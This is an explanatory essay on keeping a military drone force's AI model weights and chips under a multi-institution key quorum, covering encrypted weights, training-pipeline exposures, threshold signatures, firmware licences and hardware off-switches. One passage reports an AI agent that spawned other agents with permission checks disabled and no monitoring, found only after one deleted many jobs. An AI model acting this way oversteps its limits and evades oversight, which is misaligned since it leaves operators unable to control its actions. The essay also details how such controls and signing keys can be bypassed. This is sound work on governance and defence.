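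Both systems also assume that participants follow the instructions but try to learn what they can. SIGMA relies on a trusted dealer to hand out random numbers in advance. Some key holders may cheat, so a quorum gate would need versions that remain secure against cheating, which are usually slower.

The method could still be useful for slow decisions in a data centre. At 44 seconds a token, a 100-token answer takes about 73 minutes. That might be acceptable for a model that drafts tomorrow's patrol plan, but the holders would need a strong reason to choose this protection, because a model protected by confidential computing would produce the plan in seconds.

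### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would in principle be ideal against a hostile owner, because it lets a machine run the model without decrypting it. The commander could take the drone apart and copy everything in its memory, but still couldn't use the model without the key holders.

The drone would process one frame every 50 seconds at best and every 83 minutes at worst, by Cheng and colleagues' estimate of the slowdown. More recent systems are still slow. THOR, published in 2025, took ten minutes on one accelerator to process 128 tokens with a language model of 110 million weights, about 1/64 the size of the drones' model.

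THOR also leaves the model's weights unencrypted. Like most work in the field, it encrypts a customer's text so that the company running the model can't read it. A quorum gate needs to hide the weights from the machine that uses them, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. A defence ministry that is quoted a speed for "encrypted AI" should ask whether the system hides the text or the weights.

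| Method | In a data centre | On a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Practical now, if the holders control the building | Needs a different chip, and the commander has the hardware |
| Layers split between institutions | Fast enough, but all must take part | Only by sending camera data over the radio |
| SLIP-style hybrid | Promising | Too much delay, and easy to jam |
| Multi-party computation | Only for slow, valuable decisions | No |
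| Homomorphic encryption | Not yet for models of this size | No |

Even if the weights stayed perfectly secret, the commander's staff could eventually copy the model's abilities by training another model on recorded camera frames and steering commands. Limits on outgoing data can slow this kind of copying in a data centre, but they can't block the steering commands the drones need.

The force could therefore divide the work between two models according to how much harm a stolen copy of each would do. The drones would carry a small model that can hold a course, avoid obstacles and land. The model that recognises people and selects targets would stay on servers that the holders control, and the drones would send it pictures. A thief who copied a drone's weights would get only an autopilot, which is easy to obtain anyway. However, a drone out of radio contact could only fly home, so an enemy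 with a good jammer could disarm the force without involving the quorum. That seems acceptable for police drones over a city, but an army at the front would probably reject it.

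## Protecting the weights during training, fine-tuning and updates

Locking the drones does not protect a model that somebody copied before it left the data centre. The weights spend months there in many versions, and the people who work on them have far more chances to copy them than a drone's ground crew does.

### Where readable copies exist

Suppose the data centre trains the model for 30 days without special protection. The training system saves the weights every four hours, so a crash destroys at most four hours of work. The run produces 180 of these saved versions, called checkpoints. Engineers then test the model, fine-tune it on footage from the drones' cameras, and compress it from 28 gigabytes to 14 by storing each weight in two bytes instead of four.

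| Stage | Readable weights | Who could copy them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The current version, in the accelerators' memory | A server administrator, or an engineer whose code runs in the training job |
| Checkpoints | 180 saved versions | A storage or backup administrator |
| Evaluation | A copy on the test servers | A tester or outside contractor |
| Fine-tuning | The trained model and each adjusted version | An engineer on the fine-tuning team |
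| Compression | The large and small versions side by side | The engineer who runs the conversion |
| Testing on drones | A test version, perhaps unencrypted for convenience | A technician with a debugging cable |
| Field updates | The new version, if depot staff decrypt it to install it | A depot technician |

AI agents that write and run code belong in the last column too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led it to start other agents with permission checks switched off and nobody monitoring them. The company found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, so it might not have noticed an agent that only copied a file.

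If there are m independent exposures, each with a chance q of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^m. Besides the 180 checkpoints, there might be 20 other exposures from the training run and several rounds of evaluation, fine-tuning, compression, testing and updating. If each of these 200 exposures has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

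This figure is rough. A checkpoint from the first day is nearly useless to a thief because the model can hardly fly yet. If only the last 60 checkpoints are worth stealing, the risk falls to 7.7%. The exposures also aren't independent. If one storage administrator can read all 180 checkpoints, the risk depends mainly on whether that administrator is honest, and saving fewer checkpoints would barely reduce it.

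### Why a new key doesn't recall old copies

Encrypting the weights again under a new key does not protect a copy that has already been stolen. If the stolen copy is encrypted, the old key still opens it, and if it is unencrypted, the thief needs no key. A permissive action link (PAL) is different because the lock is in the bomb, so the old code stops working when a crew changes the code.

Changing the key protects future versions of the model, so it limits the damage if a thief has stolen only a key. The force should also delete old encrypted files and have the key holders refuse requests to unlock them. Backups make deletion difficult, since a forgotten tape from March may hold a model that somebody can still decrypt with a key stolen in April.

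A thief may not need the newest model. Suppose an update raises the share of vehicles that the drones identify correctly from 92% to 94%. That could matter a great deal to an army trying to avoid hitting ambulances, but 92% would probably be good enough for someone planning a coup. An early version may even suit the plotters better, because the engineers may not yet have trained it to refuse anything.

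An old copy can also make the next theft easier. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. An add-on with 40 million numbers takes up 80 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of the drones' model. A thief who already has the original needs only the add-on to get the updated version. The force therefore has to guard add-ons as closely as whole models.

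### Two-person approval at AI companies

AI companies have a commercial reason to solve part of this problem. In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended a system in which nobody has standing access to the most important computers, and staff have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an employee who needed access to the company's model weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. The permission then expired automatically. The company had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, and it allowed only approved software to run on staff devices. These were among more than 100 new security controls.

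The 2025 standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes attacks by nation-states, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover attacks by the people who use the two-person system. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the company's policy before May 2025 explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

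A drone force can't accept these exclusions, because its commander may be a sophisticated insider with a state's resources. The force should also specify in its rules whether "insider" includes the staff of any outside company that owns or repairs the servers.

Two-person approval is weak protection if many people can give it. Suppose 50 employees can request or approve access, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help steal the weights. The chance that at least two are willing is 8.9%. With ten employees, it is 0.43%. Under a 5-of-7 rule, at least five of the seven keyholders would have to be willing, and the chance of that would be about 0.0000002%. Two-person approval may also be only a software check that somebody could delete. Encrypting the weights to the holders' key would prevent anyone from bypassing approval that way.

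### What has changed since 2025

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, keeping the name of the 2025 standard but dropping the fixed list of required controls, which Anthropic calls "overly rigid". A risk report that month instead listed ten notable controls, which still include two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Others make privileged users log in again every hour, stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area, and reject sensitive commands sent from unapproved network locations, even with a valid password.

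The August 2026 report has the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the protection. The drone force's key holders should insist on reading the full version of any such report.

Anthropic is also testing air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much they slow work, and planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future". Its target for a wider round of security improvements is July 2027.

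The drone force should find isolation easier than an AI company does, because it trains one fairly small model for one user. An AI company has to serve millions of customers online and keep its researchers productive. Isolation doesn't stop someone from walking out with a memory card, though, so the force would still have to search people at the door.

### Why small models are easier to steal

Limits on outgoing data work best for very large models. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about two hours and 13 minutes to send, which gives a security team some time to react, but the drones' 14 gigabytes of weights take only 112 seconds.

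| What the thief sends | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Speed limit needed to make it take 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1-terabyte model | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3.1 megabits per second |
| 14-gigabyte model | 1 minute 52 seconds | 43 kilobits per second |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per weight | 28 seconds | 11 kilobits per second |
| 80-megabyte add-on | 0.64 seconds | 0.25 kilobits per second |

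A limit of 43 kilobits per second is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. Engineers could hardly work through such a connection, but a thief could still get a compressed model out in about a week.

The data centre also has to send out large files legitimately, because every update goes to 1,000 drones. These files are encrypted and look like noise, as would a stolen model that the thief had encrypted with their own key. A guard computer at the exit could solve this by blocking any file larger than a few kilobytes unless the key holders have approved its hash.

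Experts disagree about limiting the speed of outgoing data, even for large models. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry for a report on protecting weights. Some considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work. The sceptics are probably right about ordinary speed limits for a 14-gigabyte model, which is a good reason to check each file instead.

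### RAND's security levels

RAND's report introduced five security levels that AI companies and governments now use to discuss the theft of weights. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Keep all copies on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
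| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

Level 3 also needs two independent layers of defence, level 4 needs four and level 5 needs eight. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

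The levels summarise expert opinion and have not been validated against a large set of real attacks. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about level 3. Some thought its measures would stop anyone, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, and the two-person calculation supports this stricter view.

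Leading developers still seem to be around level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below that level. Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic's own August report says no leading developer, itself included, can yet keep out nation-state attackers who use new hacking methods. Level 3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic's standard excludes some of them, so "just below" is plausible.

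These levels measure how well an organisation protects its weights from spies, criminals and disloyal staff, on the assumption that its leaders want to protect them. They don't cover the drone force's main problem, which is keeping the model from its own commander. A level 5 data centre under the commander's control would keep out foreign intelligence services, but the commander could still take the model.

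### Putting the whole process under the quorum

The force can extend the quorum's control back to the start of training:

1. The seven holders create their key before training begins.
2. Five holders approve the training program, and the servers use attestation to prove that they are running it in a protected area.
3. The program encrypts every checkpoint before saving it.
4. Five holders must approve every change of form, including fine-tuning, compression and conversion for a new chip. Each approved program takes in an encrypted model and puts out another encrypted model.

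Encrypting the checkpoints takes little processor time. A checkpoint that lets training resume also stores running averages for every weight, which could bring its size to about 100 gigabytes. One fast processor core could encrypt that in about seven seconds, and would need to do so only once every four hours.

Confidential computing slows training, usually by 10–13% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The tests used a single server, so they don't show how much encrypting the traffic between servers would slow a run on hundreds of them. The figures are a better guide to fine-tuning, which often fits on one server. A two-day fine-tuning job would take five or six hours longer.

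Crashes are a bigger practical problem, because restarting from an encrypted checkpoint requires its data key. If training crashes once a day for 30 days and every restart needs five of the seven holders, there is an 11% chance that at least one restart will be delayed because too few holders are reachable. Even a prompt approval could leave expensive servers idle for hours.

The servers could avoid most of these delays by keeping the checkpoint's key in their protected memory. When one server fails, the others check its replacement's attestation and pass on the key. The holders would have to step in only if every server lost power at once. But a thief's machine could get the key by presenting a forged attestation, so the holders should also keep a list of the machines allowed to join.

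Engineers may want to try hundreds of fine-tuning settings. The seven institutions that hold the keys can't carefully review that many requests and would soon approve everything. The engineers could instead experiment on a smaller, less capable model and ask the institutions to approve only the final recipe for the full model. Some settings that work on a small model will fail on a large one, so a few extra requests are likely.

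The holders' experts also have to check what else each program can output. A compression program could produce a working encrypted model and also hide a second copy of the weights in its log files. An evaluation program should return test scores and little else. Engineers can examine the weights through a program that answers specific questions about them. RAND notes that most work with weights doesn't require free access to the whole file.

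The holders also need to know that the model they are approving is the one the engineers tested. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. The drone force could use a similar check to tie each test result to the encrypted file with the matching hash.

### Steps that still need readable weights

The weights can stay encrypted while the model is stored, backed up, sent or installed on a drone. They must be readable during training, fine-tuning, evaluation and compression, because the accelerators have to calculate with them. Testing on a drone also requires readable weights, so test drones need the same locks as the rest of the force.

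Encrypted checkpoints would cut the 200 exposures to 20 and the estimated risk of a leak from 18% to 2%. The remaining 20 would happen inside protected hardware, which should reduce the risk further if the commander doesn't control the building. The 2% risk is still far above the 0.018% risk of a wrongful release under the 5-of-7 rule. If the force can afford only one more safeguard, it should probably guard the training servers rather than add more key holders.

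Starting from a freely downloadable model would reduce the time and cost of training, but anyone could already download most of the finished product. The quorum would protect only what the engineers added. Those additions may be valuable if they include rare footage of military vehicles, but much less so if the public model can already recognise and follow people.

Updates also leave old versions in the field. Some of the 1,000 drones will be in repair shops or remote bases when a new model arrives, and a commander could ask the holders to unlock the old one on those drones. If the update fixed a fault that made the drones mistake ambulances for army trucks, approving the old version could get people killed. Each holder's device should therefore keep a list of withdrawn versions and block requests to unlock them, even when the rest of the order is valid.

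## Controlling AI chips with jointly signed firmware

Encryption protects a model's weights only until somebody copies them from a running drone. The force can also build a lock into the chip so that it runs only firmware the quorum has signed. The chip checks signatures with a public key, so a thief gains nothing by reading the key, and the lock applies to every model the chip runs.

### Secure boot, link by link

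Secure boot is a start-up process in which each program checks the signature on the next one before running it. On a drone it might have four links:

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program that the factory built into the silicon. Nobody can rewrite it. One-time fuses beside it record the hash of the quorum's public key.
2. This program reads the public key from storage, compares its hash with the fuses, and uses the key to check the quorum's signature on the boot firmware.
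3. The boot firmware checks the operating system.
4. The operating system checks the control program, which loads and runs the model.

If any check fails, the drone doesn't start. The control program in which the technician changed a five to a zero would fail the check at the fourth link. An operating system altered to skip that check would fail at the third, and so on back to the silicon.

Ordinary PCs start in much the same way. *PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, describes their hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key at the top can approve a second key, which can change the list of programs that may run. Whoever has the top key can therefore approve any program. If the drones' manufacturer kept the top key and gave the quorum the one below it, it could add another key and sign firmware without the quorum.

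### Five holders, one signature

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how a quorum can sign without assembling its private key. The protocol works with the key from the earlier five-holder example, where any three holders can act. The first three holders have the shares 24, 13 and 7. The public key is 113, and the private key is 9, which nobody has calculated.

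In round one, each holder picks two random numbers, d and e, and publishes 7^d and 7^e modulo 311. These commitments fix d and e without revealing them.

In round two, a coordinator sends the holders the firmware and the full list of commitments. Each holder's device hashes these, together with the public key and each holder's number, to get a "binding factor" b for every signer. It then multiplies everyone's commitments together, after raising each 7^e to the power b, to get a combined commitment, R. A further hash of R, the public key and the firmware gives the challenge, c. Each holder replies with a signature share:

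signature share = d + e × b + m × s × c, modulo 31

Here s is the holder's share of the key and m is the Lagrange multiplier, which is again 3, −3 or 1. If the hashes produce a challenge of 5 and the binding factors below, the numbers are:

| Holder | d and e | Commitments | Binding factor | Signature share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 2 | 224 and 49 | 3 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 7 and 13 | 2 | 2 |
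| 3 | 6 and 3 | 91 and 32 | 4 | 22 |

Holder 1, for example, computes 4 + 2·3 + 3·24·5 = 370, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 31. The three signature shares add up to 53, which leaves a remainder of 22, called z. The finished signature is the pair R = 105 and z = 22.

The chip computes the challenge c itself from R, the public key and the firmware, then checks that g^z = R × (public key)^c. The left side, 7²², and the right side, 105 × 113⁵, both equal 300, so the check passes. If a technician alters the firmware, the hash gives a different challenge. With a challenge of 6, the right side would be 1 and the chip would reject the firmware.

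For the common signature type Ed25519, Connolly and colleagues write the check as [8][z]B = [8]R + [8][c]PK. This is the same equation with addition on an elliptic curve in place of multiplication. B replaces the 7, and multiplying by 8 cancels out a few awkward points on the curve. A signature made by several people is indistinguishable to the chip from one made by a single person, so a manufacturer can use a standard verification circuit.

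The binding factors tie each reply to one piece of firmware and one list of commitments, so an attacker can't combine replies from different signing sessions into a forgery. Each holder must also delete d and e after use, because using the same pair for three signatures would give an observer three equations with three unknowns, one of which is the holder's share. Restoring a signing device from a backup could cause such reuse.

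A single bad reply makes the signature invalid. The coordinator can identify the sender by checking each reply separately, then start again with another holder. The coordinator also chooses which firmware to send the holders for signing, so each holder needs an independent way to inspect it.

The force could instead collect five ordinary signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that does this. The program keeps a list of authorised signers, ignores repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures (here, five). The chip has to store seven public keys instead of one, but everyone can see who approved what. That record is probably worth the extra storage, because the force may one day face a court.

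### Accepted firmware keeps running

A signature controls what firmware the commander may install, but not how long a drone may run it. If the holders sign version 12 in January and learn in June that the drones are following opposition politicians, refusing to sign version 13 won't stop them, because version 12 will still pass every start-up check. Petrie and Aarne likewise point out that operators can avoid new rules they dislike by not installing the update.

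The chip therefore needs an expiring licence as well. Under Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each licence names the oldest firmware version still allowed. A licence is a small file that can arrive by any route, including on a memory card, so the drone needs no internet connection. But if licences last three months, the commander can ignore an urgent update for up to three months.

The chip can measure the time with a clock or by counting its own operations. Counting is simpler, but it would let the commander save the drones' allowance for later by leaving them idle.

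The chip also doesn't have to stop completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features already built into a chip. With its chip slowed this much, a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 75 metres between processed camera frames, so this is hardly different from switching the model off.

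*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues against whole-chip off-switches because they also disrupt any other work on the same system. On a drone, that work might include flight control. The licence should therefore control the processor that runs the model, and a separate flight controller should be able to land the drone without a licence.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

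If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker has only one thing to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to its address.

Each block has its own usage allowance, which is zero when the power comes on. To raise it, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs. The block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence can't be reused because the next random number will be different.

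The signature-checking circuit takes up most of each block. Petrie estimates 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits among them. If the chip has 10,000 blocks and each attempt to bypass one has a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, an attacker who has to bypass 5,001 of them has a 0.999^5,001 chance of success, or about 0.7%. The attacker would unlock about seven of the 1,000 drones, each requiring several thousand microscopic edits. The parts of an advanced chip are also too small for most circuit-editing tools to resolve, though drone makers may use older chips with larger parts.

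This arithmetic applies only to attacks that must defeat the blocks one at a time. A mistake in their shared design could let an attacker defeat every block at once. To address this, Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. An attacker might also find a way to run the model on circuits that no block controls.

If 1,000 drones had 1,000 blocks each, every renewal would need a million signatures. At a thousandth of a second per signature, that would occupy each holder's device for about 17 minutes. The holders could instead sign one list of all the random numbers, but then every block would need extra circuitry to find its own number in the list. Because the allowance starts at zero, every battery change would also require a new set of licences unless a backup supply kept the chip powered.

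Embedded Off-Switches describes a design that has not been built. Petrie expects chips like this to take years to design and manufacture, with considerable help from the leading chip companies. He aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret, well-funded private project, so a commander who needs only a few dozen drones would be harder to stop. He leaves open who should decide on licences. He uses the quorum to guard against theft of the licensing key, and mentions approval by several independent parties only as a possible extension.

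### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEGs, which put the checks in a separate processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and its firmware can block work that breaks the rules. A sealed enclosure around both chips wipes the secret keys if someone breaks in, and it can also be set to destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses.

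The enclosure could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when somebody cuts or drills it, and a battery to keep the mesh working when unplugged. Petrie and Aarne list other ways to destroy the chip, including a surge of stored electricity and a reactive powder called nanothermite.

A drone that destroys its chip can't recover from a false alarm as easily as one that only wipes its keys.

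There are few precedents for such an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. A commander with military workshops is close to that kind of attacker. A workshop of hardware and policy researchers, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), also listed tamper resistance as an open problem.

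### How one approver could lock every chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states could jointly control the firmware. In the basic version, every approver must sign each update, and each update expires after a set time, perhaps one month at first and three months later. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

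They also consider a k-of-n rule, perhaps with more votes for some states than others. The chosen rule needs special protection, because a firmware update can change how the chip approves later updates. For example, five holders could sign firmware that lets the commander sign alone.

The extensions are meant to prevent blackmail. If seven approvers must all agree and the firmware expires on 31 March, one of them could refuse in early March to sign the next version unless it gets some unrelated concession. Every chip would lock on 1 April, so the other six would come under more pressure each day. An approver who had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips would lose nothing by waiting, and could disable everyone else's chips.

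If four of the seven can extend the old firmware, the blackmail fails. But after all seven have agreed on a stricter version, four of them could secretly extend the old one and keep using it on hidden chips, which could not detect that a newer version existed.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals that lock every chip | Approvers who can secretly keep the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
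| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies. Chips could prove which firmware version they are running, but a government could claim that the chips with the old version had been lost. Each approver's signing key could be kept in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Chips could also fall back on a limited set of permitted uses instead of locking, which for a drone might mean flying home and landing. But nobody could patch a security flaw in the fallback without the operator's cooperation.

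Aarne and Petrie were writing for states that fear a rival will switch off their chips. For a drone force, the greater danger is its own ruler, who would benefit from easy extensions. If new firmware needs five signatures but an extension needs only four, a ruler with four loyal holders can keep the existing drones flying indefinitely. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least four holders are corruptible is 0.27%, compared with 0.018% for at least five. Extensions should therefore also need five signatures, or work only once and for a few days.

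Aarne and Petrie have doubts about using flexHEGs in drones. They point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Another worry is the wartime chip swap mentioned earlier, which Petrie and colleagues call "a very difficult problem" to prevent.

### How signing fails in practice

In 2023, thieves published data they had stolen from the computer maker MSI. Binarly (2023) found that it included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products. The data also contained keys for Intel Boot Guard, the hardware check that runs before a PC's firmware, for 166 products. (Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, from two months earlier, gives 116.) The leak affected devices from other companies too, including Lenovo and Supermicro. Boot Guard records the hash of its key in fuses,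 so the owners of those machines can't replace the key.

A threshold key would have helped MSI, because a thief who broke into one company would have found at most one share. It wouldn't have prevented PKfail, a failure that Binarly described a year later. A firmware supplier had given computer makers sample code containing test keys, which they were supposed to replace, but many didn't. Binarly found 22 such keys, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST", in almost 850 kinds of device, from gaming laptops to servers.

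Somebody had also posted the private half of one test key online, in a file protected by a four-character password. There are about 81 million such passwords, so a computer trying a million a second would find the right one within 82 seconds. With that key and administrator access to an affected machine, an attacker could add another key, approve a malicious program and restart the machine. Researchers had publicly reported the problem in 2016, but affected firmware was still coming out in June 2024.

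The PKfail keys could be replaced, and CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, points to a tool for doing so. But the commander's technician could also change a replaceable key. Burning the key into fuses prevents that, but then nobody can replace it if it leaks. The drones could have fuses for a few spare keys, each generated in a separate ceremony, and move to the next only when a quorum signs the change. Inspectors would still need to read the key out of finished drones, because the factory could leave a test key in place even if the ceremony went perfectly.

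Old firmware is another weakness. Suppose version 12 has a bug that lets a technician skip the licence check. Even after version 13 fixes the bug, version 12 still has a valid signature. Chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number in secure memory and reject anything older. But a drone that never installs version 13 keeps its old minimum, so the licence should also specify a minimum firmware version.

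Chips usually also have a debugging port, which lets engineers pause the chip and read its memory during development. The factory should close the port before delivery, but manufacturers like to be able to reopen it to examine faulty chips. Anyone who can reopen it may be able to bypass the signature check, so reopening it should require the same five signatures, and each approval should cover only one named chip. Firmware with the checks turned off for testing should be signed with a separate key that works only on test drones.

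An attacker may be able to load altered firmware without a key or a port. Petrie and Aarne describe disturbing the chip's power supply at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature, which can make the check wrongly succeed. Repeating the check several times makes this attack harder.

### Signatures for a quantum future

A chip with its public key in fuses may have to rely on that key for the drone's whole service life. A drone delivered in 2027 could still be in service after NIST's 2035 cut-off for quantum-vulnerable signatures. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could then sign firmware without any of the key holders.

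Joint signing is harder with ML-DSA, the main replacement. In FROST, the holders can multiply their shares by numbers of any size because the total wraps around. An ML-DSA signature is valid only if its numbers are small, and the multipliers make them large. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes an earlier method that hides this effect with random noise, but its signatures are about 17 kilobytes, five times the normal size, and a standard chip would reject them. The paper also reports that no earlier scheme worked well with the standard format for quorums of 9 to 32, though a quorum of five is below that range.

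NIST lists the teams Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, which offer joint signing for ML-DSA, and ATMACA, which offers it for FALCON, another quantum-resistant signature. Haystack and TALH build their joint signing schemes from hash functions.

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) reports that any unmodified ML-DSA checker accepts its signatures. One version of TALUS relies on enclaves. The other assumes that most participants are honest, so with seven holders it can withstand at most three corrupt ones, while a quorum of five should withstand four. The paper also proves that an attacker can recover the key from one class of joint schemes after about 2^30 signatures (just over a billion). At one licence per drone per day, the force would take nearly 3,000 years to produce that many. At a million signatures a day, for Petrie's security blocks, it would take less than three years.

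The safest course for now is probably to build two public keys into each chip, one for an established scheme such as FROST and one for a quantum-resistant scheme. The chip would require both signatures, so an attacker would have to break both schemes.

### A locked chip or a locked model

The two gates fail in different ways:

| What the commander does | Encrypted weights | Signed firmware with licences |
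|---|---|---|
| Copies the readable weights during a mission | The gate is useless for that model from then on | The drones stay locked, but the copy runs on other chips |
| Loads a different model | The gate has no effect | The chip can reject it |
| Replaces the chip | The new chip can't decrypt the weights | The gate is gone from that drone |
| Keeps flying after the holders object | Works while the power stays on | Works until the licence expires |

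A chip lock doesn't protect a model that can run on other chips, and a model with seven billion weights can run on many. Replacements can also be cheap. The Ukrainian targeting module mentioned earlier costs at most $100, so 1,000 of them would cost at most $100,000, although a chip able to run the drones' model would cost more.

Using both gates closes most of these gaps. A commander would then have to copy the readable weights from one drone and put new chips in all the others. Copying the weights might take minutes and leave no trace, but replacing the chips in a thousand aircraft is much harder to hide.

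## Replacing key holders and recovering lost keys

A drone force may last twenty years, and in that time judges will retire, ministries will merge and devices will break. The force therefore needs rules for replacing its seven key holders. Those rules also give a ruler the easiest way to take over the quorum, because appointing five friendly holders doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

"Changing the keys" can mean any of four jobs:

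| Job | Private key | Shares | What someone can do with enough old shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the shares | Same | New, for the same holders | Rebuild the current key |
| Change the holders | Same | New, for a different group | Rebuild the current key |
| Change the quorum | Same | New, with a different k | Rebuild the current key, with as many shares as the old quorum needed |
| Replace the key | New | New | Open only what was encrypted to the old key |

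### Refreshing the shares

An attacker who broke into one holder's device each year and copied the share would have a quorum after five years. Moti Yung, the trustee whose lost key spoiled the cryptographers' election, was one of four researchers who published a remedy in 1995, called proactive secret sharing. The holders regularly add random numbers to their shares in a way that leaves the secret unchanged.

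In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the dealer hid the secret 11 in f(x) = 11 + 8x + 7x² modulo 31. To refresh the shares, the holders add the values of g(x) = 5x + 2x² to them. Since g(0) = 0, the secret is still 11.

| Holder | Old share | Value of g | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |

The first three holders can still recover the secret, since 3·2 − 3·11 + 7 = −20, which is 11 modulo 31. But an attacker who combines stolen old shares from holders 1 and 2 with a stolen new share from holder 3 gets 3·26 − 3·24 + 7 = 13 instead of 11. The attacker needs three shares from the same period.

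No single person should choose g, because anyone who knows it can turn old shares into new ones. Each holder picks a random polynomial without a constant term and deals shares of it, as in the key ceremony, and the holders add up the results. Feldman's check still works, but the holders must also check that the first commitment is 7⁰ = 1, because any other value would change the key.

If each holder has an independent 1% chance per month of losing a share to a thief, the chance that a thief collects five of the seven within five years is about 16%. If the holders refresh their shares every month, it falls to about one in eight million. The lower figure assumes the thief loses access each month. Malware that stays on a device will copy the new share too, so the holders should also clean or replace their devices.

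NIST's Threshold Call doesn't guarantee that a supplier's product can do this. In it, Brandão and Peralta require teams to discuss how their schemes could recover from attackers who move from holder to holder, but a team can discuss recovery without having built software that does it.

### Former holders who keep their shares

A refresh protects the key only if the holders erase their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have. Combining the old shares 26, 24 and 5 will always give 11. In the drone force, five people who kept their shares from the same period could rebuild the private key years after leaving office, without the current holders' knowledge.

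If each holder has a 10% chance of being corruptible, as assumed earlier, each set of seven former holders adds a risk of about 0.018%. After four complete changes of holders, the total is 0.07%. Former holders may be easier to bribe once they have lost their salaries and guards. If their chance of being corruptible is 20%, the total rises to 1.9%.

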